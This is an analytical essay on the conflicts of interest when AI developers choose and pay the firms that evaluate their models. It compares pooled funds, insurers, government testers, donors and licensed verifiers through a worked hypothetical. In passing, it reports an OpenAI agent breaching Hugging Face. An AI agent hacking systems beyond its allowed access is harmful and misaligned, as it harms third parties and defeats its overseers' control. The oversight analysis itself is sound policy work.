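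Osier now loses nothing by honestly failing a model, because Larkfield can't stop the fund from sending it more work. But Larkfield could still hint at a consulting contract. If the contract's profit would be 5 and Osier's future income is 100, Osier gains from being lenient unless the chance of exposure is above 5%. In the earlier example, that chance was 30% for a public model and 1% for one that never left the company. The fund would therefore have to bar its evaluators from other business with developers, which would rule out a firm like Accenture while it sells services based on Claude.

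A fixed fee also rewards an evaluator for doing less. If a proper evaluation costs Osier $800,000, it makes a profit of $200,000, but it could make $600,000 by skipping half the tests. Suppose Osier does eight evaluations a year and, if caught skimping, would be dropped by the fund and lose five years of profit from honest work, or $8 million. The fund repeats one evaluation in eight, so if a repeat always revealed the missing tests, skimping once would gain Osier $400,000 but lose it $1 million on average. If a repeat revealed them only a third of the time, the average loss would be about $330,000, and skimping would be profitable.

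The best evidence for this design comes from Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported much more honestly when they were assigned to plants, paid centrally and had their work back-checked. Nobody has tried it with AI developers. Congress considered something similar for credit rating agencies, but the SEC never set it up.

Pooling the money without assigning the evaluators would achieve much less. If the fund paid whichever evaluator a developer picked, Osier would still need to please Larkfield to be hired. Developers might also shop around more for favorable opinions. A developer that pays its own bills spends $3 million to get three opinions at $1 million each. If a common fund paid, the second and third opinions would cost that developer almost nothing, so the fund would have to ration them.

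Even if a developer is assigned an evaluator, it could buy another evaluation and publicise that instead, as the SEC's staff feared banks would do with ratings. The fund could reduce the damage by publishing every evaluation it commissioned, so that readers could compare the two.

### Who would run the fund

Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund by expanding one it already had. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the existing fund began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million for safety research from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Koivula and Tlaie cited the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that first ran the fund, as a precedent for independent management. But Meridian had announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has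 managed the fund directly since then. This may be acceptable for research grants, but if the Forum also assigned evaluators, developers would still be choosing their evaluators, only as a group.

A voluntary fund would also depend on its largest contributors. In the example, Larkfield supplies 40% of the fund's income, as it once did of Osier's. If Larkfield left in protest at a harsh report, the fund would have $30 million for the other three developers' 30 evaluations. After paying its staff and keeping up the same rate of back-checks, it could afford about 22 of them. The fund's managers would know this when they decided which evaluator to send to Larkfield, or whether to drop an evaluator that Larkfield had complained about. The board that inspects American auditors avoids this problem because listed companies have to pay its fees.

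The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, so the industry would no longer make those assignments. However, companies would choose whether to pay the fee that funds the body, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay out. The clearinghouse would need some way to pressure developers to join, such as large customers refusing to buy from companies that hadn't.

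Even a compulsory levy would cause arguments about who owed what. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, so a levy on capital spending would charge it less than a competitor that builds data centres to train the same kind of model. A levy on the computing power used to train and run models would be fairer, but harder for an outsider to verify.

### Assigning people with scarce skills

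Gujarat could assign auditors by lottery because many firms knew how to sample smoke and wastewater. But a lottery among all AI evaluators might assign a biologist to test a model's hacking skills, so the fund would first have to list the evaluators qualified for each kind of test, remove those with a conflict of interest, and draw from the rest.

That might leave very few evaluators to draw from. Suppose four teams can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but one employs several people who recently left Larkfield and another is busy for six months. Two teams are a small pool for a random draw, but Larkfield still doesn't get to choose between them. It could try to influence the choice by objecting that one team is a security risk. The fund would need to rule on such objections quickly and publish how many each developer had made, because a developer that kept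 objecting to strict evaluators would in effect be choosing a lenient one.

The fund could save time by preparing several teams in advance. Each developer would check the teams' security and set up their accounts before anybody knew which team would get which model. The fund could also assign individual specialists instead of whole firms, so that one expert with shares in Larkfield didn't disqualify 20 colleagues. But neither measure would increase the number of evaluators. Demand may soon grow faster than supply, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie's plan to rotate evaluators after a set period would further reduce the number available for each job.

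An assigned evaluator also needs the developer's cooperation. Koivula and Tlaie want secure testing environments, a protected channel through which evaluators could report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund has few penalties. The most serious would be expulsion, which a company trying to avoid an evaluation might welcome.

### Insurers as the evaluator's client

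Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would have insurers do or commission the evaluations, because they would lose money when an evaluation was wrong. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the law require AI developers to carry insurance against claims for the harm they cause. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. The insurer would assess the developer with its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator. It would set a premium, make the cover conditional on certain precautions and keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran. The insurer would pay any damages the developer owed for causing harm.

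Policies would normally last a year and cover the whole company, so a routine model update wouldn't need a new policy. A large new training run would trigger a new assessment, as would a decision to let the public download a model that had previously run only on the company's computers.

Developers could still shop for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that won business by underestimating the risk would lose money. Suppose a developer will cause an average of $100 million in claims a year, and three insurers make honest estimates of that figure with a standard deviation of $20 million. If each charges what it expects to pay in claims, the lowest quote averages $83 million, and the insurer that wins the business loses about $17 million a year. It soon has to raise its price or assess the developer more carefully. An evaluator that won business by being the most favourable of three would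 lose nothing and might get more work.

Insurers have paid for inspections of dangerous new technology before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the forerunner of the TÜV certifiers. In the United States, fire insurers had to pay when electricity burned down a building, so they backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which began in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers.

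Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. An AI system might instead harm someone who has never used it, for example by breaking into another company's network. Customers would then have less reason to insist on a strict test. This account of UL is plausible, but Weil uses it to argue for insurance and doesn't compare UL's accuracy before and after manufacturers started paying. UL's continued good reputation suggests that an evaluator paid by the manufacturer doesn't necessarily become lenient.

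The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, is a closer match for cases where a product harms people other than its user. One of its ratings measures how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians. The driver gains little from this protection, but nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when a car hits somebody. Insurers therefore want to know which cars are dangerous, even if carmakers dislike the results.

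Car insurers have two advantages that AI insurers would lack. They can buy any car and crash it without asking the manufacturer. They also receive many claims every year, which they can use to check whether highly rated cars cause fewer injuries. An AI insurer might go years without a serious claim, and so without finding out whether its evaluator was any good.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of losses, and that insurance pools formed under a 1957 law to cover nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers charge more when they have little evidence. This might give evaluators more access, because a developer that let them see more could get a cheaper policy. But an insurer can protect itself by charging a high price without finding out which models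 are dangerous, and a rich developer can pay that price and continue as before.

### When the loss is too large to insure

An insurer cares about a disaster only up to the amount it would have to pay. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The average harm is $20 million a year from the smaller disaster and $1 billion from the larger one. If the policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year for the smaller disaster and only $5 million for the larger. A test that led the developer to halve the chance of the larger disaster would save the public $500 million a year on average. It would save the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer wouldn't pay more than that for it.

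Weil accepts this, and says that for extreme risks the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He proposes that insurers disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, and that the government monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making every leading developer pay part of the cost when any of them causes a catastrophe, as owners of American nuclear reactors must. That would give competitors a reason to worry about each other's safety, as the main ship classification societies do.

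The government could also share the largest losses. An American programme that does this for terrorist attacks is capped at $100 billion a year, and Congress could set a higher cap for AI. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, or 160 times that cap. A public guarantee would help victims, but it wouldn't make the insurer more careful about losses that taxpayers would cover.

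Weil's best answer is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large harms. A company that stops thieves from stealing its models guards against both minor and major crimes. He points to the breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, where the safeguards that failed would also matter in a catastrophe. His answer is less reassuring for dangers that don't produce small accidents first. A model that could help design a dangerous virus may generate no claims until somebody uses it that way.

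Insurers would also have a conflict of interest after an accident. The insurer and the developer would both benefit if the victims couldn't prove fault, and a frank assessment from before the accident might be the victims' best evidence. An insurer could therefore prefer to leave doubts out of its written assessment. Compulsory disclosure would help the public but give insurers more reason to omit those doubts.

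The policy also covers only what a court would order the developer to pay. If the law makes it hard for victims to win, the insurer has little to lose and little reason to hire a strict evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie also think insurance needs strong liability laws behind it to do much for AI safety. Competition for clients could also weaken insurers' demands, as it can among the mutual clubs that insure ships.

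### Evaluators on the government payroll

In the simplest alternative, the government tests the models itself and taxpayers pay. Britain and the United States already have institutes that do this, but they usually test unreleased models only when a developer agrees. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, want to make such testing compulsory in the United States. They released a draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

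The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The evaluators would test a model before the company released it and before its own staff began to use it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two competing bills would instead rely on private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that, under the draft, companies would face civil penalties for violations and states could set stricter rules.

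Testing before internal use matters because outsiders can't check a model the developer never releases. The developer also couldn't replace an official who found a problem, just as a shipowner can't replace a port inspector. Port inspectors have exposed large differences between ship certifiers, but they leave after a few hours. An embedded evaluator would spend months among the developer's staff and might come to see the evidence as the staff do.

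The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would create a market of private assessors from scratch. It suggests that the government might do the assessments faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading developers.

The same comments show how a legal requirement can fail in practice. Under that framework, the American institute, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI had enough staff to evaluate ten, half the models would reach the public without a finished evaluation. A government that wanted to please the industry could bring this about by leaving posts at CAISI unfilled, without asking it to be lenient.

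### Political pressure, pay and secrecy

A government evaluator has no fees to lose, but its superiors may care about the result. They may want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, or they may plan to use the model themselves. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee whose department also promotes American business, would decide whether to block a model. If the evaluators expected the Secretary to approve a model anyway, they might soften a report to avoid a pointless fight.

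Political pressure could also produce a false fail. An evaluator paid by the developer rarely gains from exaggerating a danger, but officials could use safety tests to punish a company that had quarrelled with the government. Anyone checking a government evaluator would therefore have to look for both false passes and false fails.

The Federation of American Scientists warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies and blames two Supreme Court decisions in particular. Since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. This is partly why the federation wants private auditors to do the testing under federal supervision. However, a clearinghouse that assigned those auditors would face some of the same pressure.

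A firmer legal basis might protect the institutes. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute under an executive order, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft law it describes would have given the institute statutory authority and funding, which a later president could not remove so easily. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for a technical body independent of ministers and says the institute shouldn't become a regulator. Companies may talk more openly to an evaluator that can't punish them, but it also couldn't make them answer its questions.

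Governments would also have to compete with developers for staff. Suppose an official earns $200,000 and could earn $1 million at Larkfield. If a harsh report would lower the official's chance of a job there by ten percentage points, writing it would reduce their expected future pay by $80,000 a year. A ban on joining a company for two years after evaluating it would reduce this loss, but it would also discourage some of the best candidates from joining the government.

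Governments can keep secrets that private evaluators can't, which should make developers more willing to share sensitive information with them. The public may then learn only that officials were satisfied. Some evidence, such as a method of attacking power stations, clearly shouldn't be public, but officials can also classify a finding because it embarrasses them.

The SAFE AI Act's timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer that replaced its model every six months would release three new models in that time.

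A government can also fund better testing methods without running the tests itself. The OECD lists an £11 million British fund, announced in September 2025, for research and trials of new methods for checking AI systems. Such funding can reduce disagreement between honest evaluators, so developers gain less by shopping for a favorable one, but it doesn't change who hires the evaluators.

### Evaluators that live on donations

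Donors can fund a non-profit that decides what to test and asks developers for access. METR works this way, and its published criticism of Anthropic is the best evidence that such an evaluator can report unwelcome findings. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months, more than the imaginary levy would raise in a year. But that money is for METR alone, and it may have to last several years.

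Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A donor may lose interest after three years, or lose a fortune in a stock market crash. An endowment would provide steadier income and prevent the donor from withholding the next grant, but it would be expensive. At a 4% return, a $500 million endowment would provide $20 million a year, which would pay for half of the 40 evaluations in the earlier example and none of the back-checks.

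Donations don't remove the need for help from developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI, whose agent had carried out the hack, paid for them. METR could probably have afforded the tokens, since $400,000 is about 0.6% of its recent commitments. A non-profit with a budget of $2 million could not, and might have had to choose between a smaller investigation and a gift from the company it was investigating.

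Donors also influence which questions evaluators ask. If most of the money comes from people worried about human extinction, evaluators may do excellent work on that risk and very little on fraud or discrimination. No individual report would be biased, but the public would get a distorted picture of the problems with AI systems. Objections to the ties to effective altruism that Curi reported are partly about this distortion. Funding from donors with different concerns would help more than requiring donors to be neutral.

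### Evaluations that users pay for

Users of AI could pay for evaluations through subscriptions, as investors once paid for bond ratings. In a laboratory experiment, auditors were more independent when investors rather than managers chose them. Like investors, companies that use AI would want to know about faults that could cost them money.

Too few of the companies that use a model might pay to have it evaluated. Suppose 1,000 companies use Larkfield's model, and a $5 million evaluation would save each of them an average of $20,000. Together they would save $20 million, but no company would spend $5 million to save $20,000. If the evaluator charged each company $10,000, it would need 500 subscribers to cover the cost. A company that expected 500 others to subscribe could wait and get the results from one of them for free. Rating agencies had this problem when photocopiers became common,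 and a short safety finding is even easier to pass on than a book of ratings.

The evaluator could show its reports only to customers who had paid, but then the people most at risk might never see them. A bank would pay to learn whether an AI system made mistakes with its accounts, but it would have much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same system would help a stranger attack a hospital.

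A small group of large users could share the cost more easily. American car insurers funded their own testing institute this way, because each was big enough to benefit and they could agree on who should contribute. Cloud companies, banks and government departments that buy a lot of AI could do the same. But some of the largest resellers of AI models also own shares in the companies that make them, so they would have to stay out of decisions about evaluators. The group could freely test public models but would have to negotiate access to unreleased ones, perhaps by making it a condition of its members' contracts.

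### What each design leaves to the developer

The designs differ most in what they do about access and publication, which changing the payer doesn't automatically affect.

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Access to unreleased models | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as now | Developer | Developer's permission | Often the developer |
| A common fund, without assignment | Developer | Developer's permission | Depends on the fund's rules |
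| A common fund, with assignment | Fund | A condition of membership, if the fund can enforce it | Depends on the fund's rules |
| An insurer | Insurer, but the developer chooses the insurer | Developer must satisfy the insurer to get cover | Insurer and developer, unless the law requires disclosure |
| Taxpayers, under the SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Required by law | Mainly the government |
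| Donors | Donors and the non-profit | Developer's permission | Depends on the agreement with the developer |
| Users | Users | Developer's permission, unless big customers insist | Users or the evaluator they hire |

In the first Larkfield example, Osier agreed to cut the paragraph about the four crashed runs from its report. If a common fund had assigned and paid Osier, it would have had less reason to agree, but Larkfield could still have removed the paragraph if the contract gave it the final say. An insurer would have wanted to know about the crashes and might have paid for new runs without telling anyone else. Government evaluators could have demanded another week of testing and then kept the result secret. A non-profit funded by donations could have refused to cut the paragraph, at the risk of losing access to Larkfield's next model. A law requiring developers to publish evaluators'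 full findings, except for specific dangerous details, would have protected the paragraph more directly, and it could apply even if Larkfield still chose and paid Osier.

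## Checks on evaluators that developers still choose and pay

Several American proposals would let developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators, but only from among bodies that a government has licensed, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government sets a desired outcome, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and IVOs compete to certify developers against it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a version that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation, as Weil recounts.

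### What a licence adds

Supporters think legislators understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and rules written today will soon be out of date. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could then change their tests as models changed, and competition should reward those with better methods. The threat of losing their licence should stop them from competing by being lenient. Fathom wants the government to be able to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

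Losing a licence would hurt an evaluator more than a scandal alone. Osier expects a future income of 100, and an honest fail for Larkfield's model costs it 20 on average. If a scandal would cost Osier half its income, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 40%. If Osier would also lose its licence, and so all its income, the threshold falls to 20%. In the earlier example, the chance of exposure was 30% for a public model, so the risk of losing its licence could make Osier honest. The chance was only 1% for a model that never leaves the company, so the licence would make no difference there.

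Competition can also make the licence a weaker check. A developer may pick an IVO because its tests are better, but also because they are cheaper or easier to pass, and the regulator can remove an IVO for leniency only if it can prove it. New York State's emissions-testing stations could also lose their licences, but those with more competitors nearby still passed a larger share of cars.

The regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If three IVOs serve five developers, revoking one licence could leave two developers without a verifier and give the other IVOs more work than they can do. Fines would avoid this problem, as they do for ship classification societies in the European Union.

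### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for IVOs is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan lists two more Republicans and one more Democrat as sponsors. The bill went to committee. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December Trahan had put forward a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined. The revised bill still relies on IVOs, as does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of these bills has become law.

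Under the July version, a developer must hire an IVO if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO reports at least every six months and covers models that only the company's staff use, as well as others. Smaller developers, down to $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. For these audits, the bill bans payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. It leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the regulator.

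To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve the plan. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO misled the government, failed to follow its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make. This gives an IVO a good reason to put its doubts in writing, but also a reason to recommend far more than necessary, because the bill lists no penalty for a false alarm. Rating agencies may have reacted to Dodd-Frank in this way. But an IVO that wants to be rehired also has a reason to recommend too little, and nobody can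 say in advance which pressure would be stronger.

The bill's safety standard leaves a lot to judgement. An IVO must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Suppose two honest IVOs agree that a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and that the only possible disaster would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would expect $10 billion of harm and pass the model, while one that puts it at 3% would expect $30 billion of harm and fail it. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely enough to show which IVO is right, so a developer could gain a lot by finding out which one tends to give lower estimates.

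A bad report alone would not stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to send the IVO a plan to fix the problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This makes a bad report less effective, but the developer also loses less from an honest one and so has less reason to punish the IVO for it.

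### Connecticut, California and legal protection

Connecticut has gone furthest towards using IVOs. According to Weil, a law enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed in that year's session, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Connecticut's pilot | California's SB 813 |
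|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not law, revised version proposed | Enacted | Failed |
| Who selects and pays the IVO | Developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| Who licenses or approves IVOs | Commerce Department, which must revoke licences on set grounds | Consumer-protection department | State attorney general |
| Developer's legal benefit from a pass | None in the section on IVOs | Some help in court | A shield from lawsuits over harm |

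The legal benefit can change which safety precautions a developer takes. Suppose a precaution costs Larkfield $1 million and would save it an average of $5 million in damages. Without a shield, Larkfield takes the precaution. If a certificate removes all of Larkfield's liability and doesn't require this precaution, Larkfield saves $1 million by skipping it. If the certificate only halves the damages Larkfield can expect to pay, the precaution still saves it $2.5 million, which is more than the precaution costs. Weil objects to full shields because developers would do only what earned the shield.

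Connecticut's partial protection is safer, particularly if courts can give less weight to a certificate from an IVO with a poor record.

### Whether a government can judge the verifiers

Weil thinks licensing brings back the problem it was supposed to solve, because a regulator can catch a lenient independent verification organisation (IVO) only by questioning technical judgements and withstanding pressure from powerful companies. If the government could build a body with the expertise and independence to do that, he argues, it would have much less reason to leave verification to private organisations.

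Fathom answers that the government can watch how a verifier's work performs in practice, which takes less expertise than judging its methods. That should work for faults that show up often, but it works badly for rare disasters. If an IVO wrongly passes five models, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in the next year, there is a 90% chance that none of them will. The July bill also provides for panels of experts on particular risks, who would advise the regulator on granting and revoking licences. The panels would give the regulator more expertise, though they would draw on the same small group of specialists as the IVOs and the developers.

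Checking evaluations also takes fewer people than doing them. A regulator that repeated one evaluation in eight would need roughly an eighth of the staff required to do them all. But those people would have to be at least as skilled as the evaluators they checked, so Weil's objection applies more to the skill of the regulator's staff than to their number.

Funding and salaries would therefore matter a great deal. An earlier draft from June would have given the licensing job to CAISI, the existing American institute. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, it authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. The July bill gave the job to the new Under Secretary instead. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates this post, although its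 holder would have to write all the required rules within 180 days. A regulator that started this way would probably be in the weak position Weil describes.

### Registering evaluations before they start

A licence doesn't control what happens between an evaluator and its client. Larkfield influenced its result at six points, starting with its choice of evaluator, and rules could limit its influence at each one.

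A public register would expose some of developers' shopping for favourable evaluations. Before testing began, the developer and evaluator would record the model, the method and the pass mark. Readers could then see which evaluations were never publicly reported, including any the developer stopped early, and whether the pass mark had changed.

Medical researchers already register their trials, naming their main measure in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials, funded by an American government institute, of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Researchers began to register such trials in 2000. Of the 30 published before then, 17 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Later treatments may have been less promising, but the size of the drop suggests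 that registration gives researchers less freedom to find a good result afterwards.

A register of signed contracts would have missed the two firms that Larkfield turned down, so it would also have to list every firm that submitted a proposal.

### Fixing the scope and the access

Larkfield's contract gave Osier three weeks and limited its computing. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't look for an evaluator that will accept worse ones. They would also let auditors choose their own measures and change an audit's scope after an unexpected finding. A standard contract could, for example, give an evaluator another week whenever technical faults spoiled more than 5% of its runs. Faults spoiled 10% of Osier's runs, so under such a contract it could have rerun those four tasks instead of having to interpret an ambiguous result.

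The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. Larkfield can hire somebody else if Osier alone refuses to work under a three-week limit, but if every qualified evaluator refuses, Larkfield has to allow more time or go without an outside evaluation. The standard is therefore only as strong as the least demanding evaluator whose report the public will accept, and a firm outside the forum could win work by ignoring the standard.

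In a letter, the forum proposed conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. These evaluators need firm terms even more than others do, because a company that can withdraw their badges and accounts at any time can end an investigation without changing the report.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, is less demanding. Its guidance recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. The Forum does accept that these assessments can add independent methods and expertise and build confidence in a company's safety claims.

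Some limits on access are unavoidable, so readers need to know how much an evaluator could see. The July FRONTIER Act would require every IVO report to describe any important limits on scope, access or information. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would summarise these limits in a label. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. A label would make it harder for Larkfield to present a three-week test as a full audit.

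### Editing and publication

An evaluator with a right to publish can release a report without its client's approval, but the client will still want to protect real secrets. The July bill deals with this by requiring the IVO to give the full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't quietly get a paragraph removed at that stage. The developer could still press for changes to an earlier draft, unless the rules required the IVO to keep its drafts.

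The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, security, public safety, people's privacy or its methods of preventing risk, and it must describe and justify each redaction. The federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad.

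Under these rules, Larkfield could probably still have hidden Osier's paragraph on the four crashed runs from the public, because it described methods of attack. But readers would have known that something was missing and why, and the government would have had the full text. If Larkfield could redact only the dangerous details, Osier could have published the sentence "four further runs failed for technical reasons, and counting them as successes would put the score above the threshold" without explaining the attacks.

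### Dismissal, dependence and personal ties

A long contract only postpones the pressure on an evaluator to please a client that might not rehire it. A rule about dismissal could discourage the developer from replacing the evaluator. When an American listed company changes auditors, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any important disagreements with the old auditor from the past two years. The old auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI evaluators would need to cover contracts that a developer lets run out, since Larkfield could get rid of Osier without dismissing it. The July bill's section on IVOs doesn't restrict changes of IVO or require an explanation for them, although the regulator might add such a rule.

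Caps on income from one client would be hard to apply. If only five developers are big enough to need an IVO, and one IVO serves them all equally, each supplies 20% of the IVO's income from this work. An IVO with no other income could not meet the limits of 10% or 15% used in other fields. With a client that pays $10 million a year, a firm needs a total income of about $67 million to stay under 15%. Accounting and consulting firms could meet the cap easily, but they are the firms most likely to sell other services to developers. Without a ban on consulting for the same client, a cap would replace one source of dependence with another. The cap should also apply to the team doing the evaluation, because Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron even though the firm as a whole hardly did.

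Evidence from American auditing gives only weak support for banning evaluators from consulting for the developers they evaluate, but a ban would do the public little harm if enough qualified firms remained.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. These could remove many of the best people from a small field. Suppose the field has 200 specialists, and 50 of them left a developer in the past two years, ten from each of five developers. Barring them from evaluating any developer would remove all 50. Barring them only from evaluating their former employer would remove ten from any one job and still address most of the conflict of interest.

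Disclosure costs less than any of these rules, but the coin-jar experiment suggests that disclosing only the payment can make things worse. It would be more useful to list the firms that bid for the work, the changes Larkfield requested and the runs Osier left out, because this would show readers where to look for bias.

### Liability for false assurance

An evaluator that had to pay for the harm caused by a false pass would have more to lose from leniency. The July bill would instead make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If Osier knowingly hid a flaw and the model then destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners couldn't sue Osier. A summary from the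 Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) mentions fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the bill's reporting rules. The section on IVOs has similar fines, but only for developers.

Some protection from liability may be justified. Unlimited liability adds little deterrence for a small evaluator, which can't lose more than it has, but the prospect of a huge lawsuit could keep insurers and careful firms out of the market, or make evaluators fail nearly everything they assess. Brundage and colleagues want to protect evaluators that act in good faith, but only if they follow established practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

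A law could do this by basing penalties on whether the evaluator did what it said it did, rather than on whether the model later caused harm. An evaluator that reported tests it never ran, or left out a result it knew was important, might owe ten times its fee. On a $1 million evaluation, that would be $10 million, which is enough to matter to a small firm but wouldn't expose an honest one to ruin over a mistake. Victims and courts would still need to find out what happened during the evaluation. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An Osier analyst who saw a paragraph removed would be one of the few people able to report it.

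### Repeating a share of the evaluations

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Accreditation would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm qualified to test a model's hacking skills couldn't automatically assess its use in biology. Accreditation shows that a firm was able to do good work when it applied, but someone still has to check whether it did so for a particular client.

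This body could check an evaluation at three depths. The cheapest check is to read the evaluator's files and rescore the saved records of the model's attempts, which would have revealed Osier's four crashed runs. The body could also repeat the same tests on the same version of the model. The most expensive check is to have a new team design its own tests, but only this check is likely to find a danger that the first evaluator's method couldn't detect.

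Repeated tests rarely give the same result, even when both evaluators are honest. If a model succeeds at about 25% of tasks, and each evaluator draws 40 tasks at random, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points from chance alone. A back-check that found 35% where Osier had reported 25% would therefore prove little. Across 16 such checks, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 2.4 points. An evaluator whose scores were on average 5 points too favourable to its clients would then stand out, as Gujarat's auditors did. Checking the saved records avoids most of this noise, because both evaluators score the same attempts.

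Suppose Osier considers giving a false pass to a model that will stay inside Larkfield, where the chance of exposure is 1%. Honesty is more profitable for Osier only if that chance is above 20%. The auditor of auditors repeats a random share of evaluations, and a thorough repeat has a 60% chance of proving that a pass was false. If it repeats a quarter of them, it has a 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, chance of exposing Osier. Adding the 1% chance of exposure by other means brings the total to about 16%, which is still below 20%.

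| Share of evaluations repeated | Chance of exposure, thorough repeat (proves 60% of false passes) | Chance of exposure, superficial repeat (proves 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 25% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | 31% | 11% |
| All | 60% | 21% |

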